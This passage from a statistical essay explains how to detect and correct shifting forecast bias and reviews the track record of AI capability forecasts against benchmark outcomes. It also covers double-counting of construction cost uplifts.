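With an allowance of 0.5, the step is (4 − raw error)/8, which is positive whenever the raw error is below +4. Those are also the questions on which the raw forecast was closer than the corrected one. The step is proportional to the change in squared error that the correction caused. On a question with raw error e, adding 8 points changes the squared error by (e − 8)² − e², or 16 × (4 − e), which is 128 times the step. Under the chart's rule, she therefore drops the correction once it has added 640 more squared points of error than it has removed since the sum last left zero.

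### False alarms and late detection

After the bias vanishes, the sum rises by 0.5 per question on average, so it takes about ten questions to reach 5. For independent, normally distributed errors there is a more exact approximation. If the corrected forecasts are too high by δ standard deviations on average, the expected number of questions before the sum passes h is

(exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²), where Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166

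With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this gives an average run length of 10.3 questions before an alarm when the whole bias of one standard deviation has vanished (δ = 1), and 938 questions before a false alarm when nothing has changed (δ = 0). SAS, a statistical software company, advises choosing h and k so that the run is long without a shift and short after one, but changing either value to lengthen the first run also lengthens the second. The table keeps k at 0.5.

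| Limit h | Questions to notice that the bias has vanished | Questions to notice that it has halved | Questions between false alarms | Chance of a false alarm within 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 10 | 39 | about 92% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 17 | 119 | about 57% |
| 4 | 8.3 | 27 | 338 | about 26% |
| 5 | 10.3 | 38 | 938 | about 10% |

The last column is there because the average alone can mislead. Simulations in the manual of SigmaXL, another statistics program, show that the waits vary widely.

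The best limit depends on how long biases usually last. Correcting by 8 points after the bias has vanished adds 64 to each question's expected squared error, doubling it, and dropping a correction that is still needed adds the same amount. If biases in some field last about 50 questions, a limit of 5 leaves roughly ten questions in each 50 with the wrong correction and seldom raises a false alarm. If they last only 15, most of the new period will be over before the chart signals the change.

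A forecaster who predicts four AI benchmark scores a year would need about two and a half years, or ten questions, to notice that a bias of one standard deviation had vanished, and nine or ten years to notice that it had halved. These estimates assume independent errors. If one new AI system sets all four scores each year, the wait to notice that the bias had vanished approaches ten years. Correlated errors also cause false alarms, because one surprise moves the sum several times.

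A gradual change takes longer to detect. If the same bias fades evenly over ten questions instead of vanishing at once, the sum takes about 17 questions to pass 5.

An alarm doesn't prove that the bias changed. The chart is calculated as if the 8-point correction were exact, but an estimate from five errors has a standard error of nearly half a standard deviation. If the true bias was only 4 points all along, the chart will raise an alarm after about 38 questions on average. She should reduce the correction whether the bias changed or was overestimated, but the old errors are still useful if it was overestimated and mostly aren't if it changed. A forecaster who doubts a correction from the start can begin the sum above zero. According to JMP, a maker of statistical software, this speeds up the response to an error present at the beginning and has little effect otherwise.

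### Finding a change in a long record

Economists more often test a finished record for bias, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. Rossi tested the Federal Reserve's and the Survey of Professional Forecasters' forecasts of US inflation two quarters ahead. The forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for about two decades afterwards, but the usual regression test on the full record did not detect bias. Unbiased forecasts would have produced a result at least that extreme about 80 percent of the time.

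She then repeated the test in a rolling window, a block of consecutive forecasts that moves through the record one step at a time, and took the largest result. That result was well above the threshold for both forecasters. The threshold has to be higher than for a single test, because the most extreme of many windows will look unusual even if nothing has changed.

The fluctuation test applies the same idea to two competing forecasts, which can be the raw and corrected versions of one forecast. Giacomini and Rossi (2007) describe it in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*. Roughly, the test takes the difference between the two forecasts' squared errors on each past question, averages these differences over a rolling window, divides by their standard error, and plots the result between two boundary lines. If the curve crosses a line, the two forecasts were not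 equally accurate throughout. In the invented series, the correction reduced the squared error by 64 squared points per question over the first four questions and increased it by 84 over the next eight. The average over all twelve, an increase of about 35, would hide the early improvement.

Rossi shows the same pattern in exchange rates. Over the whole record since 1973, interest-rate-based forecasts of the pound against the dollar were about as accurate as assuming no change. The fluctuation test shows that they were more accurate than that assumption in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

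For sudden changes, Giacomini and Rossi offer a different test that also estimates the date of the break. It searches only from 15 to 85 percent of the way through the record, since a date near either end would leave too few cases on one side. With 40 resolved questions, it can't place a break within the last six, which matter most to a forecaster deciding whether to keep a correction. A third procedure monitors new results as they arrive, using a threshold that starts at about 2.8 standard errors and rises to 2.9 by the time the record has doubled. Repeated checks against the conventional threshold of 1.96 would eventually raise a false alarm.

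These tests need long records. In their application to models of the European economy, Giacomini and Rossi used windows of 70 quarters. One model seemed to pull ahead in the 1990s, but its lead disappeared when they removed the trend from each window separately instead of from the whole record. An apparent change can therefore also come from data preparation. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*, add that the rolling version may be worse than the ordinary test at finding a constant bias in a small sample, because each window uses only part of the data. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, recommend simpler tests for a change in the average difference.

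### Which errors to keep after a change

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that a forecaster who believes her bias has changed is often better off keeping some of her errors from before the change. Including them pulls the estimate towards her old bias, but it also makes the estimate less noisy than one based on only a few recent errors.

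For a simple average the comparison takes one line. Suppose she has n₁ errors from before the change and n₂ from after it, and the bias moved by d. Using all of them leaves an expected extra squared error of (n₁/(n₁ + n₂))² × d² + σ²/(n₁ + n₂), and using only the new ones leaves σ²/n₂. Keeping the old errors is better if

|d| < σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 20 old errors, 5 new ones and σ = 8, the limit is 4 points. The table gives the extra squared error for three choices.

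| Change in bias (points) | 5 new errors only | 5 new and the latest 5 old | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| 8 | 12.8 | 22.4 | 43.5 |

When the bias has moved by 4 points, keeping some of the old errors works better than keeping all or none of them. The old record becomes less useful as new outcomes arrive, and after 20 new errors the limit drops to about 2.5 points. Pesaran and Timmermann prove the corresponding results for regressions. It is better to use more old data when the change is small, when few cases have followed it, and when errors became noisier at the same time.

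But she knows neither d nor the date of the change, and Pesaran and Timmermann note that both are usually poorly estimated. They propose testing windows of several lengths on the most recent forecasts and keeping the length that did best, which may work well if the change was large and clear. They also propose averaging the results from several windows, which is likely to be better for small changes. If the latest five errors average +1, the latest ten +4 and all 25 +7, averaging the three gives a correction of +4. In *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, they instead run a cusum backwards from the newest data to find where the window should begin.

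All of this assumes that the bias won't change again before the next outcome.

### Keeping the range honest

A forecaster who can't tell when her bias changed can still make sure that her stated ranges contain the outcome as often as she claims. Conformal inference builds such a range from past errors. If 90 percent of her past errors were smaller than 14 points, her 90 percent range is the forecast plus or minus 14. This is valid when the new error resembles a random draw from the old ones, but after the bias changes, it no longer does.

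Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, repair this by letting each outcome adjust the width of the next range:

new working miss rate = old working miss rate + γ × (target miss rate − latest miss)

The method records a 1 if the latest outcome fell outside the range and a 0 if it fell inside. Suppose the target miss rate is 10 percent and γ, the step size, is 0.05. An outcome inside the range raises the working miss rate from 10 to 10.5 percent, and the next range is slightly narrower. A miss lowers it from 10 to 5.5 percent, so the next range has to be wide enough to cover 94.5 percent of past errors. After three misses in a row, the working rate is below zero, and the method gives a range that includes every possible value.

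Gibbs and Candès tested this on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with γ set to 0.005. They plotted the four stocks for which a fixed miss rate had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive ranges consistently covered close to 90 percent of outcomes over two-year periods for these four stocks, and did well on the other eight.

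They also prove that, whatever happens to the data, the share of misses over T forecasts differs from the target by at most (0.9 + γ)/(Tγ) when the working rate starts at 10 percent. With γ at 0.005, guaranteeing a gap of no more than 5 percentage points takes 3,620 forecasts, or about 14 years at one per trading day. With γ at 0.1 it takes 200 forecasts, or ten years at 20 questions a year, but then two misses in a row are enough to produce an unlimited range. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the ordinary guarantee because it holds only on average over the whole stream. Ranges that are too narrow for a year and far too wide for the next can satisfy it. The method also doesn't remove the bias, so a range that misses at the target rate may still surround a forecast that is off-centre.

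### The wait for the first error

A chart or test for a change in bias can use an error only once the outcome is known. That delay was up to 11 days in Glahn's temperature corrections, and it is at least five years for a five-year forecast.

Suppose a forecaster publishes a five-year forecast every January and corrects it by the average of her latest ten known errors. In January 2026, those errors belong to forecasts she made between 2012 and 2021, which are nine and a half years old on average. If she changes her habits that month, the first error to reflect the change will be known in January 2031 and the tenth in January 2040. Until 2031, she would be correcting her new forecasts entirely with errors from before the change. Ten errors are probably too few for the cusum here because the forecasts overlap. Together they cover only 14 years, which is fewer than three separate five-year periods.

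A forecaster can get some information about her bias before her five-year forecasts resolve. Her one-year forecasts help only if her bias over one year is a guide to her bias over five, and a person can be accurate about next year but far too cautious about the distant future. If she raises her 2031 forecast in 2027 and again in 2028, those revisions already show part of the error in her original forecast, though they can't reveal a bias that stays constant.

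A change in the world shows up in forecast errors much sooner than a change in the forecaster's bias does. If whatever she forecasts speeds up in the middle of 2026, the forecast due in January 2027 will be too low, and the next four annual forecasts probably will be too, because she made them all before the jump. That would give her five errors in a row on the same side by 2031. If she used those errors to correct her newer forecasts, she would be adjusting forecasts made after she had seen the jump for errors she made before she had seen it.

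## In which direction have AI capability forecasts been wrong?

AI forecasts for a year or two ahead have been resolving since about 2020, so there is now a record from which to estimate a correction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) expresses the common view that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. This has mostly been true of scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers test AI systems. But forecasts of computing power, research papers and public concern about AI were too high, and on one well-known benchmark the error changed direction from one year to the next.

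Five projects supply most of the resolved forecasts:

- In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform that rewards accurate forecasters with money. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score any AI system would have on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) covers the second year.
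- Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned an AI tournament in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023.
- The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts in 2022 from 169 people, some of them experts in a subject and some superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong track record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions with known outcomes.
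- AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 what would happen that year. Epoch AI published an analysis of their answers.
- The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, puts new questions every month to experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

The table gives the median forecasts from these projects. It also uses the crowd median from Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*. The outcome at the start of 2025 comes from Barnett's (2021) question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. Errors are in percentage points unless the row has another unit.

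| Forecasters and date of forecast | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August 2021 | MATH (competition maths), June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| Hypermind, August 2021 | MMLU (multiple-choice exams), June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Hypermind, August 2021 | Video recognition, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Hypermind, August 2021 | Recognising images altered to fool the system, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |
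| Metaculus crowd, 2022–23 | MATH, June 2023 | 76.3% | 69.6% | −6.7 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | MATH, 2024 | 80% | 94.8% | +14.8 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% chance | Happened | Positive |
| 2025 survey | RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| 2025 survey | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
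| 2025 survey | Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| 2025 survey | OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| 2025 survey | FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| 2025 survey | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | +$14.4bn |
| 2025 survey | Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | −1.4 |
| Panel experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | At least +19 |
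| Panel experts, spring 2026 | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Open |

### The jump on MATH and the year after it

When the first contest opened, the best AI system scored 6.9 percent on MATH. Forecasters expected slow improvement, but ten months later the best score was 50.3 percent. Steinhardt wondered whether the prizes, about $20 per person per question, had been too small. The contest's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. But he had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, whose software had no such limit. They gave AI only about a 25 percent chance of passing 50 percent on MATH by 2026, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the miss.

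Chance explains some of the size of the MATH error. The language model Minerva raised the record from 7 to 50 percent, and its developers published the result on the day the question resolved. Had they published a day later, the outcome would have been about 7 percent and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. The four errors from that contest average +11.6 points, with a standard error of 9.1, and the average without MATH is +3.0.

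A year later, the Metaculus crowd's forecast for MATH was too high. The outcome was 69.6 percent, below even the forecast's 25th percentile of 70.7 percent. Steinhardt, who had by then registered his own forecasts, was slightly too high on MATH and too low on MMLU, but both outcomes fell well within his ranges.

The direction of the 2023 error on MATH also depended on a rule about training data. The paper that set the record included a second method that scored about 10 points higher, but the rule excluded it. If it had counted, the crowd's median forecast would have been about 3 points too low instead of 7 too high.

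### Forecasts for 2024 and after

In 2022, around the time of Minerva, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast the scores AI systems would reach in 2024. Experts gave a probability of 21.4 percent to the score that AI systems reached on MATH, 25 percent to the one on MMLU and 43.5 percent to the one on QuALITY, a reading test. Superforecasters gave 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent. The experts' 43.5 percent forecast was hardly an error. The gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 was a much bigger surprise, since experts had given it 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

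The +14.8 for MATH in the table is uncertain because it compares the experts' median, which Steinhardt reports, with the outcome of a Metaculus question that had its own rules. The experts' 95th percentile was 95 percent, so they would have given a score of 94.8 or more only about a 5 percent chance. Their reported probability of 21.4 percent suggests that the tournament counted a lower score. If so, the true error is smaller.

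For 2025, the survey respondents were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The four errors measured in percentage points average +6.6, with a standard error of 6.0, which is barely enough to make a full correction worthwhile on average. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome, and across the five benchmarks an average of 81 percent of those ranges did.

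On Cybench, some respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a strong result would suggest that their systems could carry out cyberattacks. Others had not extended the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents reasoned that companies were training hard for this test and that scores tend to rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale.

Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held the SWE-bench scores down, because earlier checks had found faults in only 5 to 10 percent of the problems. But in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, ones that AI systems often failed. It reported that at least 59.4 percent of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, which amounts to 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. The forecast of 88 percent may therefore have been close to or above the highest score a system could reach without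 having seen the answers.

Published outcomes can also change. Epoch AI first reported a score of 66.3 percent on OSWorld and later revised it to 72.6, which doubled the forecast's error from +6.3 to +12.6 percentage points. OSWorld's developers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecast and the outcome don't refer to quite the same test.

The panel's 2026 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The forecast was for the best score so far, so the 2026 outcome can't be lower than that. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the set has only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The top four earlier systems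 had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The 19-point error amounts to about three problems.

### Revenue, papers and public concern

Prieto's analysis of the Metaculus tournament is the clearest evidence that the direction of error depends on what people are forecasting. For each question, he found the percentile of the crowd's probability distribution at which the outcome fell. If a crowd is unbiased, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Across all 69 questions they roughly were, so he found no evidence of bias.

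When he separated the questions by type, he found that outcomes for benchmarks tended to be higher than the crowd expected, while outcomes for computing power and the number of research papers tended to be lower. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly lower than expected, but chance could explain the difference. Errors in opposite directions had cancelled in the total, as errors in inflation forecasts from different decades did in Rossi's tests. A correction estimated from all 69 questions would have been close to zero and left the benchmark forecasts too low.

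Prieto himself doubts that the overestimates reveal much about AI, because some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months depends on conference deadlines. He also notes that nobody else had thoroughly checked his results, and that most of the questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT.

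He also examined a smaller Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020, with 34 resolved questions, and again found no evidence of bias. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts were unbiased, because just 11 of the questions asked for a number. With so few, the average percentile would have to be below about 33 or above 67 to be two standard errors from 50. An analysis from July 2021, which Prieto summarises, looked at 64 resolved AI questions and found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected progress to be *faster* than it was. A forecaster who had studied the record that summer would have had little reason to raise her forecast for MATH.

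The largest error in the 2025 survey, relative to the forecast, was an underestimate of revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies was $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents a starting point of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the correct starting point. About 40 percent of the error therefore came from old data, which the organisers can fix, and the rest came from revenue growing faster than almost anyone expected.

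Respondents erred in the other direction on public opinion. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4 percent to 2 percent, but it rose to only about 0.6 percent. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a small round number.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk rating of its systems in four areas. OpenAI dropped one area, persuasion, from its framework and raised the rating in the other three. Respondents had put the probability of an increase at 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If those probabilities were right and the events independent, the chance of all three increases was about 12 percent, which is too high to count as evidence of bias.

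The forecasters who underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own forecasts on its *Predictions* page. Of 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The misses don't show that the forecasts were too optimistic overall. Most of the forecasts predicted that a named event would happen within a year, and such a forecast can fail only if the event doesn't happen. The list also leaves out events that the forecasters never thought of.

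### Experts, superforecasters and enthusiasts

At least until 2025, experts and superforecasters differed more in the size of their errors than in the direction. Across the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, experts gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7 percent. Over all 38 resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Most individuals in both groups were less accurate than a simple rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

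Superforecasters' AI forecasts may have been lower than the experts' because they had less information. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave a 95 percent chance that the MATH score in 2024 would be below 55 percent, around the time Minerva reached 50 percent. Steinhardt suggests that they may have run out of time to update, and that some of the experts may have known about Minerva. A correction for "superforecaster bias" would then partly be a correction for not knowing about recent results.

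*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from Steinhardt's contests that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress, but the evidence on experts is weaker. In 2022 it consisted mostly of Steinhardt's recollections of informal conversations and of his own expectations. A year later, he compared generalists with experts who had written down numerical forecasts for a small reward, and the experts did better.

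People who expect rapid progress made smaller errors on benchmarks, and some of them overestimated progress. AI Digest surveyed people recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The median forecast was too high on one benchmark and nearly exact on two. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

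Staff of the AI Futures Project, an organisation that forecasts AI progress, were even more optimistic. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer did worst relative to other respondents on SWE-bench Verified, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen on RE-Bench, in each case because they forecast too much progress. Kokotajlo and Larsen had helped to write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. All three still finished in the top 41 of 413, helped by Cybench, where they had expected more progress than the others, and by public opinion, where they had expected less change. Raising their benchmark forecasts by the average error of the Hypermind crowd would have made some of those forecasts less accurate.

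Forecasting well in one year has not guaranteed forecasting well in the next. Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, but her software forecasts for 2026 looked too low to her within weeks. She had also predicted that no AI system would get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By mid-year she believed that this forecast had failed too, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous, as she recounts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

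The panel's forecast for METR's time horizons may also prove too low. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest task that an AI system would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest such task when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, a rate that had already proved too slow for the horizon at 50 percent success. The outcome seems likely to be well above 3.4 hours, although METR sometimes revises its estimates downwards.

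### How many independent cases are there?

The direction of the forecast error is known for 16 test results from the contests since 2022: the 12 benchmark scores in the table, the Olympiad result, MMLU in 2023, and MMLU and QuALITY in 2024. The outcome was higher than forecast in 13 of them. A fair coin would land heads at least 13 times in 16 flips only about 1 percent of the time, so the bias looks well established.

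But the 16 results are not independent, because one new system can raise many scores at once. The 2023 records on MATH and MMLU both used GPT-4. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55 to 71.7 percent and the best on FrontierMath from 2 to 24 percent. o3 was one of the first systems to work through a problem at length before answering, and forecasters who had not expected this approach to succeed underestimated scores on several tests for the same reason.

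The FrontierMath forecasts erred in opposite directions before and after OpenAI announced o3. The median survey answer was about 30 percent below the eventual score before the announcement and about 10 percent above it afterwards. The +0.7 point error in the table combines the two groups, and neither was that accurate. The later group had also started from a score that was probably too high. OpenAI measured 24 percent for o3, but Epoch AI's best result in its own tests was 18.7 percent.

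Suppose that any two errors from the same year have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for errors with a common cause, *n* results from one year then count as *n*/(1 + 0.5(*n* − 1)) independent results. The four results from 2022 count as 1.6, the two from 2023 as 1.3, the three from 2024 as 1.5 and the six from 2025 as 1.7. With the one from 2026, the total is about seven. If results were equally likely to be above or below forecast, the chance of at least six out of seven independent results being above it would be about 6 percent. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, and the calculation treats the years as independent, which they may not be, since the same research methods kept improving scores throughout.

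Having many forecasters doesn't help, as in the Good Judgment Project, because the 421 people in the 2025 survey all forecast the same five benchmark outcomes. The number of independent outcomes grows by only one or two a year, however many contests there are.

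## What happens when forecasters have already corrected themselves?

The record of AI forecasts is public, and forecasters can read it. A forecaster who learns that her benchmark forecasts have been too low will probably raise the next ones. Anyone who then adds a correction estimated from her old errors is correcting a bias she has already partly removed.

### Correcting a corrected forecast

Suppose outcomes used to be 10 points higher than a forecaster's predictions on average. She notices this and starts adding 6 points, so outcomes are now only 4 points higher on average. An outsider who knows only her old record then adds 10 more, which makes the forecasts 6 points too high on average, a larger error than the 4 points that remained after her own correction.

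If a forecaster has removed a share s of an old bias b, the remaining bias is (1 − s)b. By the break-even condition, correcting for the full b again helps only if (1 − s)b is more than half of b, which means she has already removed less than half of the bias.

| Points she already adds | Her remaining bias | Bias after the outsider adds 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | 0 |
| 3 | +7 | −3 |
| 5 | +5 | −5 |
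| 6 | +4 | −6 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 |

A forecaster who shrinks her correction sensibly will often have removed more than half of the bias. In the example of the five test scores, the best estimate of the weight was about 0.8, so an outsider would have little left to correct.

An outsider usually doesn't know how much the forecaster has already added. If every amount from 0 to 10 points is equally likely, adding another 10 points and adding nothing both leave an expected squared bias of 33.3, while adding 5 leaves 8.3. An outsider who knows nothing about her adjustments can therefore reasonably add half the old bias, although the forecast will still be 5 points too low if she has never looked at her record and so added nothing.

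### Contingency plus uplift

Construction cost estimators write down their own corrections, which makes the overlap easier to see. They begin with a base cost, the cost of the planned work if nothing goes wrong, and add a contingency allowance for risk, often a fixed 10 percent. For larger projects, they may run a Monte Carlo simulation and use its average, called the risk-assessed cost.

An uplift calculated from overruns on base costs already covers the events that contingency is meant to pay for. Under the 2020 update for the Department for Transport, planners should therefore add the uplifts to the base cost only. The department's existing guidance used smaller uplifts, which planners added to the risk-assessed cost where one was available. De Reyck and colleagues compared the two sets of figures. The last column below is the risk allowance at which both methods give the same budget for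 a road.

| Stage of a road project | Uplift in the existing guidance | Average overrun on base cost, 2020 update | Risk allowance that reconciles them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic outline case | 44% | 48% | 3% |
| Outline case | 15% | 25% | 9% |
| Full business case | 3% | 22% | 18% |

De Reyck and colleagues think the different starting points may explain the gap, which is small at the first stage, when few projects have a risk assessment. The allowances that reconcile the figures are only rough, because the figures come from different sets of projects.

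Suppose a road at the full business case has a base cost of £100 million and a risk-assessed cost of £118 million. Adding 22 percent to the base cost gives £122 million, and adding 3 percent to the risk-assessed cost gives almost the same figure. Adding 22 percent to the risk-assessed cost corrects the forecast twice and gives £144 million. If the road then costs £122 million, the risk-assessed cost was £4 million too low and the £144 million budget was £22 million too high.

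De Reyck and colleagues accept adding an uplift to either the base cost or the risk-assessed cost, as long as the uplift comes from errors measured from that same cost. They see a case for starting from the risk-assessed cost, because it usually predicts the final cost better. Their data on British rail projects illustrate the danger of mixing the two. The median overrun was 40 and 60 percent of the base cost at the two earliest stages, but about zero at the three later stages, where they measured it from the risk-assessed cost. Adding the 2020 update's 19 percent median uplift for rail to those later estimates would have put the typical budget about 19 percent above the final cost.

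The 2020 update also suggests a way to use the uplift without adding it twice. Planners can calculate one budget from the uplift and another from the risk assessment, both starting from the base cost, and compare them. A large gap may mean that the project team has misjudged its risks. According to the update, uplifts are more reliable early in a project, and risk assessments are more informative later, when there is a detailed plan to assess.

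### Have planners adapted to the uplifts?

A contingency allowance appears in the budget, but a planner who expects an uplift can lower the base cost without leaving a record. Park (2021) repeats this warning in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, along with the warning that project teams tend to spend whatever budget they have.

Park's results are the closest thing to a test of these warnings. A 2002 review for the British Treasury found an average overrun of 38 percent on 50 large public projects, and uplifts became compulsory the following year. Park found an average overrun of 5 percent on 39 large transport projects approved after that and completed before 2019. If planners had lowered their estimates enough to cancel the uplifts, overruns would probably have stayed near 38 percent.

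But the uplifts are too small to explain the improvement. Thirty-five of the 39 projects were in Park's road category, and the 2004 guidance set a 15 percent uplift for roads to give them an even chance of staying within budget. A project that costs 38 percent more than its original estimate still overruns by 20 percent after a 15 percent uplift. Something else must have changed, and the mix of projects is an obvious candidate because the 2002 review was not limited to transport. Park also left out projects still under construction, which probably include some of the worst overruns. These differences could have hidden a good deal of adaptation by planners.

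The evidence is also unclear on whether teams spend everything they are given. The British budgets were meant to give each project a 50 percent chance of finishing within budget, and 62 percent did, so some teams did not spend their whole budget. But with 39 projects, a share at least that high would occur about one time in ten if the true chance were 50 percent. In the United States, where budgets were meant to give a 70 percent chance, the median of 68 projects finished exactly on budget. Teams that spend whatever they have would produce that result, but Park did not test this explanation.

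Park's estimates include contingency, so they can't show whether planners lowered the base cost. A direct test would compare base costs for similar roads before and after 2003. Park also had to take the earlier average from the 2002 review, because the government no longer held records of the older projects. Park's data also don't show whether contractors raised their prices once they knew budgets included an uplift.

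### A crowd forecasts its own bias

In July 2023 Open Philanthropy published the analysis in which Prieto found that the Metaculus crowd had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. A Metaculus employee asked Prieto in the comments how likely the crowd was to underestimate progress again on a similar number of new questions.

Prieto replied that he was about 80 percent confident that the crowd had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but he gave no figure for the future. He wrote that the bias might not last, because AI progress could slow or forecasters could have learned to expect more. He would not have bet on a slowdown, but he expected that forecasters had already adjusted somewhat, and said that he certainly had.

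Prieto also explained why the crowd's opposite error, on computing power, might not continue. He attributed the largest misses to a jump in graphics chip prices, probably caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Those causes were temporary, so a forecaster who lowered her next computing forecasts because of these misses could be correcting a bias that no longer existed.

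The employee then announced a Metaculus question about the crowd's future bias on benchmarks. An answer of 0.5 meant the forecaster expected no bias or was unsure of its direction. A higher answer meant the forecaster expected the crowd to keep underestimating progress, and a lower one meant they expected it to overestimate progress, for example by overreacting to Prieto's post. The employee also reminded participants to update their benchmark forecasts if the crowd's answer was far from 0.5.

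That reminder makes the question harder to answer, because a crowd that acts on its answer changes the outcome. Suppose the result would be 0.65 if nobody reacted. If the crowd answers 0.65 and raises its benchmark forecasts enough to remove a bias of that size, the result will be 0.50, not 0.65. An answer of 0.575 would be right, because the crowd would then remove only half of the bias. An outsider who used an answer of 0.65 to correct the crowd's benchmark forecasts would need to know whether the crowd had already acted on it.

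Forecasters can also react to a finding that doesn't hold up. In July 2021, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found weak signs that forecasters had overestimated AI progress. Anyone who lowered their MATH forecast that August in response would have made one of the largest underestimates on record even larger.

### Collecting forecasts before feedback

To avoid correcting the same error twice, an outsider has to estimate the correction from forecasts that include the same adjustments as the forecasts being corrected. Survey organisers can arrange this by asking for a forecast before showing participants their past errors. They then estimate the correction from earlier first forecasts and apply it only to new first forecasts, even if participants later revise their answers.

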